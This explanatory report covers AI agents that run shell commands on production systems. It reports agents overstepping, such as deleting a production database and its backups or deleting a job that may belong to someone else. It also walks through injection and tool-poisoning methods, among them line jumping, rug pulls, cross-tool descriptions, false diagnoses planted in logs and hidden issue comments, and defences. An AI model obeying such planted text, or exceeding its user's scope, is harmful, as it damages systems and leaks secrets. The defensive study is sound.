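# Prompt injection, polluted tool descriptions and misread context in AI agents that run shell commands on production systems

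## How text reaches an agent that runs shell commands

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result before choosing again. Many agents now act through the shell, the program that takes typed commands. Companies let some of them work on production systems, which real users or a business depend on. An agent may run a harmful command there because someone planted instructions in a file or web page it reads, or because a tool has a false or malicious description. It may also do so without anyone meaning harm, because it is wrong about which machine it is on or how much its user wanted it to do. In each case, the problem starts with the text the model has in front of it when it chooses its next command.

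### The authority of a shell command

A shell command is a line of text that names a program and what the program should work on. One line can list a folder, restart a web server or delete a database. The operating system runs the line under the account of whoever opened the shell, and it checks only what that account may do, not who wrote the line or why. An agent's command therefore has all the permissions of the account the agent runs under. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, says the agent can run "any command you could run". The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance, warns that an attacker who takes over such an agent can do as much damage as one who takes over the developer's own computer.

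How much damage a mistake does depends on the system. Companies usually test changes on a staging system, a copy of the production system that customers use. Deleting the wrong table in staging may take somebody an afternoon to fix. Engineers use the term blast radius for how much a single action can damage and how far people can undo it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two levels: a contained surface, where a mistake has little impact, and a shared or production surface, where it spreads to others and nobody can reverse it. Some agent software makes contained mistakes easier to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so the user can restore it, but Anthropic warns that changes to remote databases and deployments have no such checkpoint. In the PocketOS incident of 2026, as Ji and colleagues recount it, an agent that was reportedly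 working on a staging task deleted the company's production database and its backups.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose an engineer at a company with a booking website asks an agent to find out why the search page is slow. The agent's model cannot run commands itself, so a program called the harness sends it text, runs the commands it requests and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process step by step for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other coding agents follow the same pattern.

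The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model has when it chooses its next action. In Codex, the context includes general instructions for the model and a list of tools, each with a description of what it does and how to call it. One of the tools is the shell, and others may come from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents. The next message covers which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission. The remaining items are, in order, a message that gathers standing instructions from several sources, a short message with the current folder and the name of the shell program, and the engineer's request.

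The short message about the environment includes a folder and a shell name, but these don't show whether the configuration in that folder points at the production database or the staging one. Unless other text in the context states this, the model has to infer it from file names, settings and the output of its commands.

The model now produces text, which is either an answer for the engineer, ending the turn, or a request to use a tool. Here it requests a command that prints the last few hundred lines of the web server's log. The harness checks the request against its permission rules, runs the command, appends the output to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. The log shows that searches wait several seconds for the database, so the model next requests the database settings, then an old ticket about the same symptom, then the release notes of the database software.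 Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of such calls in a single turn. At the end the engineer gets a short message explaining that the search runs a query that has no index to speed it up.

The model's next command depends on the entire context, so a sentence in a log can influence a command much later in the session. When the context fills up, the harness replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic cautions that this may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. An engineer who wrote "do not restart anything" at the start cannot be sure that the instruction is still in the context two hours later.

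### What needs permission

Restarting a database can disrupt a server in a way that reading a log does not, so the harness can require a person's approval before running a command the model requests. Claude Code offers several permission modes. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, though a built-in set of read-only commands needs no approval. A looser mode lets the agent edit, move or delete files inside the project folder without asking. Plan mode lets the agent do research and propose changes but not edit the source files. The least restrictive mode skips nearly all checks.

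Auto mode uses an action classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks proposed actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a research preview in March 2026 because people tire of approving commands and stop looking closely. It became available to all users in July. According to Anthropic's documentation of the permission modes, interactive sessions in current versions start in auto mode by default. Auto mode checks the user's own rules first, and normally allows or blocks a command immediately if it matches an "allow" or "deny" rule. Most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder then pass automatically, and nearly everything else goes to the classifier.

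In the booking example, the agent could read the log in either mode without approval. Only the restart would need approval from the engineer or the classifier. This makes sense if the concern is damage to the server, since reading a log changes nothing. But it also means that permission rules mostly restrict the agent's actions and leave it free to read text that other people wrote, which then enters its context.

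### Where other people's words come in

The engineer wrote only one sentence of the agent's context. The outside material that OWASP lists for coding agents includes issue reports, code comments, documentation, error traces, web pages and tool descriptions. OWASP warns that anyone who can write to one of these can influence the agent. The table shows where the main sources come up in the search for the slow page.

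| Text | When it enters the context | Who may have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | When the harness loads the tools | Whoever runs the outside MCP server |
| Standing instruction files in the project | At the start of the session | A colleague, or an outside contributor whose change somebody accepted |
| An error message that the engineer pastes into the request | With the request | A customer, or a stranger on a forum |
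| Log lines and error traces | After the agent reads the log | Visitors to the site, since logs often record what they typed |
| Old tickets and comments | When the agent looks for earlier cases | Anyone who can file a ticket |
| Release notes and web pages | When the agent looks something up | Anyone who can publish or edit the page |

Tool descriptions reach the model as part of its setup, before it has done any work. An attack through them is called tool poisoning. Pasted text arrives inside the engineer's own message, so no label separates a stranger's words from the engineer's. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) describe attackers who exploit this by adding instructions to text that people copy from a website.

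### Why the model has no firm boundary

A visitor's words in a log would matter little if the model reliably read them as evidence about the slow page and never as an order. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, could not do this. He asked it to translate into French a text that contained an order to write something else. The model followed the order, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks. Willison (2022) named the problem prompt injection the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, though Willison has since credited a user called @himbodhisattva with coining the term four months earlier. In agents, prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user.

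Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack on websites that use SQL, a language for querying databases. A carelessly written website builds its query by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types a piece of SQL can change what the query does. Programmers prevent this by sending the query and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models' current architecture.

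David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why the cure for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A database handles commands and data by different mechanisms, so a programmer can keep them apart. A language model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, from all the text so far, and the engineer's request and the visitor's log line are both just earlier tokens. He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer privileges gets it to act on their behalf. An agent on the booking company's server has the engineer's privileges, while a visitor to the website has almost none.

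Developers try to build a boundary by wrapping each piece of context in markers that label its role, such as system, user or tool, and training the model to give some roles more weight. OpenAI trains its models to rank system messages highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and then tool results, which are the text that commands and other tools return. A model that has learned this ranking should ignore malicious instructions in a tool result. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that the boundary has proved brittle in recent evaluations.

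In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) give one explanation, which is that a model internally represents text that sounds like a user much as it represents text from a user. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of the role markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. When they then wrapped real user messages in the marker for tool results, the classifier still gave the messages a 76 to 88 percent probability of being user text across four models.

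Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent send a secret file to an outsider by hiding the instruction in a web page. The success rate was 2 percent when the instruction was furthest from user text in the model's internal activity, and 70 percent when it was closest.

Ye and colleagues examined the internals of four moderate-sized models, and whether the largest models work the same way is an open question. In a separate test on six OpenAI models from 2025, plain hidden instructions worked at most 2 percent of the time on five of them and 26 percent on the smallest open one. When the attackers added text in the style of the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70 percent. Ye and colleagues conclude that models have learned to recognise familiar attacks but not to identify where text comes from. If they are right, a good score against known attacks is weak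 evidence that a model will resist new ones.

### Direct and indirect injection

In Goodside's demonstration, the attacker typed the text himself. This is direct prompt injection, in which the person at the keyboard tries to override the developer's instructions to the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an attacker can also do this indirectly, by leaving instructions in something the model is likely to retrieve later. An innocent user then sets them off with an ordinary request. They found that text on a web page, hidden from the reader, could steer the version of Microsoft's Bing Chat that ran beside the page. They argued that letting a model process untrusted text is close to running a stranger's program.

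Indirect prompt injection is the main concern for an agent with a shell. A visitor who can write only to the log gains far more by tricking the agent than the booking company's engineer, who can already run any command the account permits.

### Four causes of a dangerous command

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes four possible explanations for an agent doing something dangerous, only one of which is an attacker. Any of the four could lead an agent investigating a slow page to cause an outage.

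An overeager agent understands the goal but does more than its user would approve. After finding the slow query, it might take an administrator's password from a settings file and rebuild the database table, although the engineer had asked only for an explanation. An agent that makes an honest mistake misjudges what its commands will affect. It might run a heavy test on the production database, thinking it is the staging copy. Under prompt injection, a line in the log or the ticket makes the agent do an attacker's task instead of the engineer's. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this last cause in practice, though it tests each model for it before release.

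This report covers prompt injection, polluted tool descriptions and misread context. It leaves out misalignment, which raises separate questions about how developers train models. The distinction between the three matters most for prevention. For example, a filter that catches hostile text won't help when an agent mistakes production for staging, because no hostile text is involved.

Overeager behaviour and honest mistakes are harder to tell apart, so this report groups them as misread context, meaning an agent's honest error about the environment, the target or the scope of what its user asked for. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. The agent may have believed the job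 was the user's, or it may have overstepped by guessing when it could have asked.

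## Instructions hidden in tool descriptions

Suppose the booking company connects its agent to an outside MCP server that offers database tools. The model has to work out what these tools do from descriptions that the server's operator wrote. The operator may have hidden instructions in those descriptions, or may have described the tools wrongly.

### How an agent learns what tools exist

When the harness connects to an MCP server, it requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an input format that specifies what information a call must supply. The harness adds all of this to the context. Calling one of these tools runs the server's code.

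The protocol sets no limit on the length or content of a description. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) examined eleven popular agent frameworks and OpenAI's plain API, and found that none of them checks the server's text before the model reads it. The model can't check the text either, because it has no access to the server's code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's only information about a tool when it chooses one is the description.

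The tool list can change while the agent is in use. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, a server that supports change notices should send one when its tools change. Since July 2026, a server can also state how long a client may keep a list before requesting it again, according to the Model Context Protocol Blog (2026). Some harnesses no longer load every description at the start. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions a search function that lets the model look up tools on demand, which saves room in the context.

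### Influence without a call

A poisoned description can influence the model before any permission rule applies. The security company Trail of Bits calls this kind of attack "line jumping". In *Jumping the line*, its researchers wrote a tool description that falsely claimed the user's operating system required a prefix on every shell command. The prefix would have let any account on the machine read and change the user's home folder. The applications they tested, including Anthropic's Claude Desktop, followed the instruction while working with other tools, so the agent never had to call the malicious one.

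The attack works because the model reads all the tool descriptions together. Luca Beurer-Kellner, who helped discover it, explains that most clients join them into a single prompt. The model must treat each description as guidance on how to behave, not only as the label developers take it for, because an honest description may tell it to use a different tool for large files.

Beurer-Kellner and Fischer made the problem public in Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025). They built a server with a single tool that added two numbers, and connected it to the coding agent Cursor. The tool's description contained an instruction to read a settings file and a private key for logging in to other computers, and to pass both along in an extra input field. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor followed the instruction.

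Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog showed a short tool name and hid most of the input, including the key, so the call looked like an addition. Many clients at the time did not show tool descriptions to users. The researchers ran these demonstrations on their own servers, and the results don't show how often such an attack would succeed.

### Malicious, changed and cross-tool descriptions

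The adding tool had a malicious description from the start, and a careful company might refuse to install it, but a description can also become malicious after installation. In the "rug pull" that Beurer-Kellner describes, somebody publishes a useful tool, waits until people rely on it and then changes the description. The model then reads the new text, although the user approved only the old version. *MCP Tools*, by Beretta, Carlock and Pease, notes that such a change does not necessarily trigger a new request for approval.

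A cross-tool description changes how the agent uses another tool. Invariant Labs tested this by connecting Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious one. The malicious server's description contained a made-up technical reason for sending all email to the attacker's address. Cursor did so, even when the user had named a different recipient. The user saw Cursor use only the trusted email tool. Invariant Labs warned that if the malicious server's operator adds the instruction after approval, the server may never appear in the log the user sees.

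For an agent on a production system, the cross-tool description is probably the most serious of these, because the agent already has a shell and the attacker's own tool can be as simple as a calculator. Trail of Bits' example was of this kind and aimed to change every shell command the agent wrote. A company that checks only what a new server's tools can do will therefore underestimate what the server can make the agent do.

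### Descriptions that are wrong by accident

A tool description can mislead an agent even when no attacker is involved. A developer might change the code and forget to update the description, or describe a feature that nobody built. Shi and colleagues used a checker built on a language model to compare tool descriptions with the code behind them in 2,214 real MCP servers. It flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools, or 9.93 percent, and 35 percent of the servers had at least one flagged tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

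Some of the cases that Shi and colleagues inspected by hand would matter a good deal on a production system:

| What the description promises | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Submits an order to a financial exchange once the user has approved it | Submits the order without asking |
| Runs database queries "safely" on salary records | Runs any query, including ones that change the records, and saves the result |
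| Saves generated code to a file | Also changes the file's permissions |
| Converts a PDF on the user's own computer | Uploads the PDF to an outside service |
| Repeats a message | Adds a secret key from the server's settings to the reply |

An agent relying on the exchange tool's description would have good reason to call the tool without checking with its user, since, according to the description, a check would follow. Overstated functions were the most common fault, accounting for 35.4 percent of the flagged tools. Undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere, accounted for 24.8 percent.

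The overall rate may be somewhat too high. On 400 real tools that the researchers had checked themselves, their checker found 192 of the 197 mismatches and wrongly flagged 8 of the 203 tools without one. If it made errors at the same rate across the whole collection, around 600 of the 1,907 flagged tools would be false alarms, leaving about 1,300 with a wrong description.

Vague descriptions are far more common than false ones. Hasan and colleagues scored 856 tools from 103 servers and found at least one flaw in 97.1 percent of the descriptions, while 56 percent did not state the tool's purpose clearly. They used a demanding standard that counted missing usage advice and unstated limits as flaws. In one of their examples, the description of a tool for share prices mentioned a start and an end date but did not define either as an input, so the model requested several years of prices instead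 of a few weeks around last March. With share prices this wastes time and money, but the same gap in the description of a tool that deletes records could lead an agent to delete far more than it should.

In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,831 servers and found 3,449 cases in which a description gave an input the wrong meaning, 931 in which it left out behaviour and 773 in which it left out side effects. They also tested how wording affects an agent's choice among servers that do the same job. The model chose the server with a well-written description 72 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. A clear description can therefore lead an agent to choose a server even if its code is poor.

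None of the three studies gives a separate figure for how often a description is wrong about the environment. At the booking company, for example, someone could write "resets the test database" when the server can reach only the staging copy, and a year later a colleague could change the server's settings so that it connects to production. Comparing the description with the code would not reveal the error, because neither would have changed.

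Fuller descriptions help only up to a point. When Hasan and colleagues had a model rewrite the descriptions to fill every gap, agents' task completion rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points. But the agents also took 67 percent more steps and did worse in about one in six comparisons. Shorter versions of the rewritten descriptions often worked just as well.

### How often poisoned descriptions work

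In August 2025, Wang, Gao and colleagues published *MCPTox*, the first large measurement of attacks through tool descriptions. They took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and used language models to draft poisoned descriptions, each paired with a harmless user request that might trigger it. They put each poisoned description into the model's context beside the server's real ones and recorded which tool the model requested. An attack succeeded if the model requested a harmful action through one of the legitimate tools. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, although its counts for the three types of attack add up to 1,497.

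Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5 percent. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest, at 72.8 percent. Attacks that altered one detail of a call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, worked more often than attacks that made the agent do something unrelated. Every model refused outright in fewer than 3 percent of cases. Wang, Gao and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack, and suggested that this was because they follow instructions better. The success rate against Qwen3-8b, a small model, rose from 14.0 to 41.8 percent when the researchers switched on its reasoning mode.

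*MCPTox* showed which tool calls models requested but did not run them. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models in each of the twelve set-ups with 45 attack scenarios, and ran the calls the models requested. Each agent had a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate program stood in for the attacker's computer and recorded anything the agent sent to it.

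The attack succeeded in 22.9 percent of the runs that gave a result. In 255 of the 2,113 successes (12 percent), the secret reached the attacker's computer, and in another 487 the agent contacted that computer without sending the secret. In most of the other successes, the agent sent its request to a fake tool that only recorded the call, so the secret could not have reached the attacker. The 12 percent figure is therefore a low estimate of how often the same behaviour would lead to theft outside a test.

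The attacks succeeded 0.4 percent of the time against Claude Fable 5, 1.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4 percent against GPT-5.5, 43.7 percent against Mistral Large 3 and 49.7 percent against Amazon Nova Pro. Newer Claude models did much better than older ones, but attacks succeeded about twice as often against Mistral Large 3 as against Large 2. So the 2025 finding that more capable models are more vulnerable no longer holds as a general rule, but newer models are not always safer either.

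Comparing the two studies model by model would be a mistake. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.9 percent in *MCPTox* and 3.6 percent in the 2026 test, which suggests that the tests measure different things.

Even the low scores may understate the risk. Shaikh and Montaruli built their scenarios from published techniques, and acknowledge that some models may have seen similar attacks in training. Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion raises the same concern about any test that uses familiar attacks. The averages also include scenarios that rarely work. Success ranged from none in 209 runs for one type of attack to 52 percent for another, and a real attacker would choose the more successful types. Recognising an attack also doesn't always prevent it. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the prompt injection in its own text but still made the harmful call.

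The 2026 test mainly measured data theft. It did not measure deleted records or outages, which a production team may fear most.

### Which defences fit which descriptions

Invariant Labs' first recommendation was to show users the full text of tool descriptions. This gives a reviewer a chance to spot a malicious or cross-tool description before the model reads it. But there can be a lot to read, since the descriptions from a single large server can take up 10,000 to 17,000 tokens or more, according to Atlassian's *MCP Compression*. Beretta and colleagues say that an attacker can also write instructions in invisible characters, though such attacks never succeeded in Shaikh and Montaruli's runs. Reading the text does little to catch an honest mistake, because a description such as "Resets the test database" looks fine even when it is wrong.

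Pinning detects changes made after approval. The client stores a fingerprint of the approved text, a short code that changes if even one character of the text does, and rejects a tool list that no longer matches. Trail of Bits recommends a less strict version that accepts whatever the server sends first and alerts someone to later changes. The fingerprint also has to cover the input format, because the name of an input field can be enough to make a model fill it with private information, as Beretta and colleagues show.

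Pinning a description preserves any attacker's instructions that were already in it. Pinning also does not check the tool's code, so the operator of a remote server can change what a tool does without changing its description, and the fingerprint will still match. At the booking company, the reset tool's pinned description would match on the day the tool first wiped the production database. Shaikh and Montaruli examined no set-ups that compared one tool list with the next, and they did not measure how well such comparisons work in practice.

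In one test, a scanner looked for encoded text, unusual length and wording that resembles an instruction. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Some of the attacks it missed did not use the description at all, and others used wording that its patterns did not cover. Six of the nine false alarms were descriptions that named another tool for a legitimate reason. A stricter scanner would presumably catch more attacks but also flag more of the ordinary guidance that models need.

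Scanners designed to find attacks also miss most unintentional errors. On the 197 real mismatches in Shi and colleagues' test, the scanner Agent Scan raised an alert for 50 and MCP-Shield for 21. Their own checker found 192, but it needs the tool's source code, which a company may not be able to get for a remote server that someone else runs.

Connecting fewer servers reduces the risk from all of these descriptions, and Trail of Bits advises users to disable any server they don't need. This helps most against cross-tool attacks between servers, though a single malicious server is enough when the agent has its own shell. It also makes the agent less likely to confuse tools with the same name. The protocol asks for unique names only within one server, and Wang, Li and colleagues found 7,894 cases of repeated names. The framework Pydantic AI refuses to load two tools with the same name, although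 its developers did not design this rule as a defence against poisoning. The rule blocked the 14 scenarios that reused a legitimate tool's name and lowered the attacks' overall success rate on the framework to 16.6 percent, compared with 23 to 26 percent on most others.

The more useful measures against wrong descriptions are outside the text. Shi and colleagues recommend that developers update descriptions together with the code, and that clients restrict what uncertain tools can access and ask for confirmation before a tool changes anything. The booking company could give the reset tool an account that works only on staging, so that the tool would fail on production regardless of its description.

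### What the protocol asks of clients

Besides its description, a tool can carry annotations, which are optional labels for properties such as whether it only reads data or can destroy it. A client may use them to decide when to ask for confirmation. According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol Blog, a client should assume by default that a tool with no annotations can change things. The server's operator writes both the description and the annotations, so if a harness lets tools marked as read-only run without approval, a false label lets a destructive tool run without approval.

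Both the 2025 version and a 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol specification state that clients must treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In the documentation for one of the protocol's official software development kits, *Class ToolAnnotations* warns that annotations may not describe a tool's behaviour faithfully. The latest version of the protocol dates from July 2026. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, published that November by lead maintainers Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), sets out how the next version will be developed.

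That rule is about annotations. For descriptions, Shaikh and Montaruli found that the November 2024 version of the protocol sets no mandatory requirements and states that security is "implementation-defined". The US National Security Agency likewise concluded in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that secure defaults depend on careful implementation, clearer specifications and better validation tools.

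Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about these and related weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of the MCP software development kit replied that the host application should protect against changed descriptions by reviewing tool calls. LangChain, the most widely downloaded of the frameworks, said its library should pass on exactly what the server provides and not validate it. Microsoft pointed out that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. Deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, said it expects users to vet an MCP server as they would any other outside service, and promised to make this clearer in its documentation.

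## Instructions hidden in files, tickets and logs

The booking company could avoid tool poisoning from outside MCP servers by disconnecting them all. But to find out why the search page is slow, its agent would still have to read visitors' requests, customers' complaints and other people's notes on similar faults.

### Who can write what the agent reads

A source is more dangerous the more people can write to it and the more often the agent reads it. The table ranks the main sources for an agent that investigates faults on a public website, starting with the most exposed.

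| Source | Who can write to it | When an operations agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and other records of the running site | Anyone who can send the site a request, even without an account | In almost every investigation |
| Error reports in a tracking tool | Often anyone who copies a public key from the site's code | When someone asks it to fix reported errors |
| Tickets and comments | Anyone with an account on a public project; customers and staff on a private one | When a ticket starts the work or may describe an earlier case |
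| Web pages | Anyone, though the agent has to find the page | When it looks something up |
| Project files | Colleagues, contributors whose changes somebody accepted, and authors of imported files | Instruction files in every session, other files as needed |

This order is a judgement about operations work and would change for other jobs. A coding agent, for example, reads project files constantly and may never open a production log. Files come last because someone usually has to approve a change before it enters the project. But an attacker who gets past that person gains more, since the harness gives some of these files to the model as standing instructions.

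### How a visitor's words get into a log

Telemetry is the stream of logs and measurements from a running system. Logs record single events such as a failed login, metrics track quantities such as memory use, and traces follow one request through the parts of the system. Software writes all of this automatically, so it looks trustworthy.

An error log entry is most useful if it includes what the user sent. When a visitor requests a page that doesn't exist, the web server may log the requested address. When a login fails, it may log the username. The visitor chooses both, and can enter a whole sentence as the username.

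*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, a paper by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues for the USENIX Security conference in 2026, studies what an attacker can do through logs. "AIOps" is short for AI for IT operations, which includes agents that diagnose and repair faults. The attacker in the study has no special access and doesn't know which agent or model the company uses. The attacker can't edit the logs, but can make the site write new entries by sending requests that fail.

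The researchers built a tool that explores a site's public pages and sends faulty requests to every input it finds. In a demonstration on a social network application, the tool's 120 requests produced 29 records containing the attacker's text.

The same requests can also trigger the agent. In the main experiment, the agent started whenever the site returned more than 100 errors within a minute. The test applications had no faults of their own, so the attacker created both the incident and the evidence about it.

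### False evidence in place of an order

Goodside's early attack on GPT-3 told the model to drop its task and do something else. Pasquini and colleagues left the agent's task unchanged and planted text giving a plausible but false cause for the errors, along with a repair that seemed to fit. At the booking company, an attacker might write in a log entry that the latest version of the database caused the failed searches and that an older version works. The agent is looking for a cause and a repair, and finds both in this entry. If it installs the older version and that version has a known security hole, the attacker can break in.

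The researchers call this adversarial reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system finds a shortcut that appears to meet its goal but isn't what people wanted. In this attack, an outsider plants the shortcut.

Some of the planted text recommends a specific repair, so evidence and instruction can be hard to separate, but the distinction still matters for defence. A model that could tell perfectly which words came from its user and which from a log, and never obeyed orders in the log, would still need the log to learn what had gone wrong. It could therefore still believe a false explanation. Better separation of roles, which Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion might encourage, would solve only part of the problem.

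In one run, the agent checked network and memory measurements, read the web server's log and accepted the attacker's explanation. It also looked up the exact version of the server software, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to its diagnosis. The researchers worry that such accurate details make a false diagnosis more convincing to the person who reviews it.

### What the experiment measured

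The tests used a social network, an online shop and a hotel reservation service from AIOpsLab, a set of simulated environments for testing operations agents. The researchers ran two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, each with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The agents could read telemetry and run shell commands. The attacker tried to get the agent to make one of three harmful repairs: adding an untrustworthy software source, installing an old version with known security holes, or weakening a security setting.

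The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The average attack success rate across the 180 trials was 90 percent. It was 97 percent on the social network, 92 percent on the shop and 82 percent on the hotel service. On the hotel service, the attacker's text could appear only inside recorded URLs. URL encoding garbled the text, and the agent often ignored it.

Attacks succeeded 84 percent of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96 percent against the older GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that more advanced models are more likely to notice when a log entry is malformed or contains advice that is out of place. Of the three goals, installing an old version had the highest success rate, at 93 percent, probably because engineers often do the same thing for good reasons.

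For comparison, the researchers replaced the false evidence with ten standard prompt injection phrases and tested them on the combination that had been easiest to attack. None of these attempts worked, although the same agent had accepted a false diagnosis. The agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of the attempts and ignored it in most of the rest. Two of three detectors designed to catch prompt injection missed all of the false evidence, and the third caught 15 percent.

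A trial counted as a success if the agent's solution matched the attacker's repair, whether or not anyone carried it out. A language model made that comparison, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 trials they checked by hand. The main limitation is that the two models date from August 2024 and April 2025, so the 90 percent figure may not hold for the models companies use now.

Newer evidence indicates that this route still works on some models. In *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, Mikhalev (2026) tested an agent that sorts failures from Cypress, an automated website-testing program. A customer's note ended up in a failure message, which the harness passed to the model. One of three open models acted on the note in 156 of 165 runs, although the restrictions around the agent held.

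### Removing outsiders' text from telemetry

An operations agent rarely needs to know exactly what a visitor typed, so AIOpsShield, a defence by Pasquini and colleagues, replaces visitors' text before the agent sees it.

Before the agent goes into service, the shield sends a harmless marker word through all the site's inputs and searches the telemetry for it. Any record that contains the marker has a part that outsiders can control. A language model then writes a template for each such record, labelling the outside text, for example as a username. Once the agent is running, the shield matches incoming telemetry against the templates and replaces the outside text with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one username appears in forty errors. Engineers can still read the original logs.

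The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel service and 132 for the shop. When the researchers repeated their attacks with the shield in place, none succeeded. To check whether the shield made the agent worse at its job, they gave the Flash agent with GPT-4.1 twelve tasks, three times each. It succeeded in 18 of the 36 attempts without the shield and 17 with it.

These twelve tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a wrongly set network port and an unregistered database user, and neither depends on what a visitor typed. If the booking site's search failed only for hotel names with an apostrophe, the shield would hide the one clue the agent needed. The test therefore supports the claim that the shield does little harm when the fault is in a system's configuration, but not when unusual input triggers the fault.

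The researchers acknowledge that the shield can miss an input that the setup never reached or a record too loosely structured for a template, and that it doesn't protect against text from other sources, such as a malicious tool. The test used only the original attacks, so the results don't show how well the shield would work against an attacker who knew about it and looked for gaps. The company would presumably have to repeat the setup after each new release of its site, since new code can write new kinds of records.

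### Error reports and tickets

Error-tracking tools make the attacker's task easier because they are designed to accept reports from outside. For example, a website sends error reports to Sentry, a popular tool, using a key that is publicly visible in the site's code, so anyone who copies the key can send a false report.

In June 2026 Tenet Security, which specialises in protecting agents, demonstrated an attack that used a false report formatted to look like Sentry's own repair advice, as Muncaster (2026) explains in *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report through MCP and ran the attacker's code with all the developer's permissions. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, this could give an attacker keys to cloud services and private source code. The agents ran the code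 even when instructed to ignore untrusted data.

Tenet reported that its attack succeeded 85 percent of the time across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The Next Web describes the work as controlled tests, while Muncaster describes more than 100 real-world targets. The software company Pinggy says on its blog that the organisations had consented, which would reconcile the two accounts. Pinggy also says that most of the failed attacks involved agents that asked for confirmation before running unfamiliar code.

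Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with keys that would accept a false report. Such a key lets an outsider put text into an organisation's error tracker, but the organisation is at risk from this attack only if it also has an agent that reads the reports.

Sentry added a filter for the specific text in Tenet's demonstration and reportedly declined to go further, calling a deeper fix "technically not defensible". Real error messages often contain pieces of code, so Sentry can't easily tell a false report from a true one. Replacing outsiders' text with labels would not help much either, because an outsider wrote nearly everything in a false report.

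Other disclosures in 2026 involved the tickets and proposed changes that software projects receive. The code-hosting site GitHub calls these issues and pull requests, and strangers can usually submit both to public projects. In June Microsoft described an attack that puts instructions in an HTML comment. Browsers don't display these comments, so a maintainer who opens the issue won't see the instructions, but an agent that reads the raw text will still receive them.

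Microsoft researchers found that hidden instructions could make an automated version of Claude Code on GitHub leak secret keys. According to HEAL Security, someone with a leaked key could impersonate the project's automated workflow or get further into connected systems. Anthropic released a fix on 5 May 2026.

*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, July 2026) reports a similar problem in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing code and tracking work. Hidden text there could lead a coding agent to access sensitive data with a developer's permissions. Defra, Britain's environment department, warns in *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* that a bug report might also carry a hidden instruction to delete a whole code repository. Defra says administrators can restrict which areas of the service an agent may read. That helps if the agent's job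 doesn't involve bug reports, but an agent that fixes bugs has to read them.

### Project files and imported instructions

Developers often download files that tell a coding agent how to work, such as a set of style rules for a programming language. The harness loads these files as standing instructions too, no matter who wrote them.

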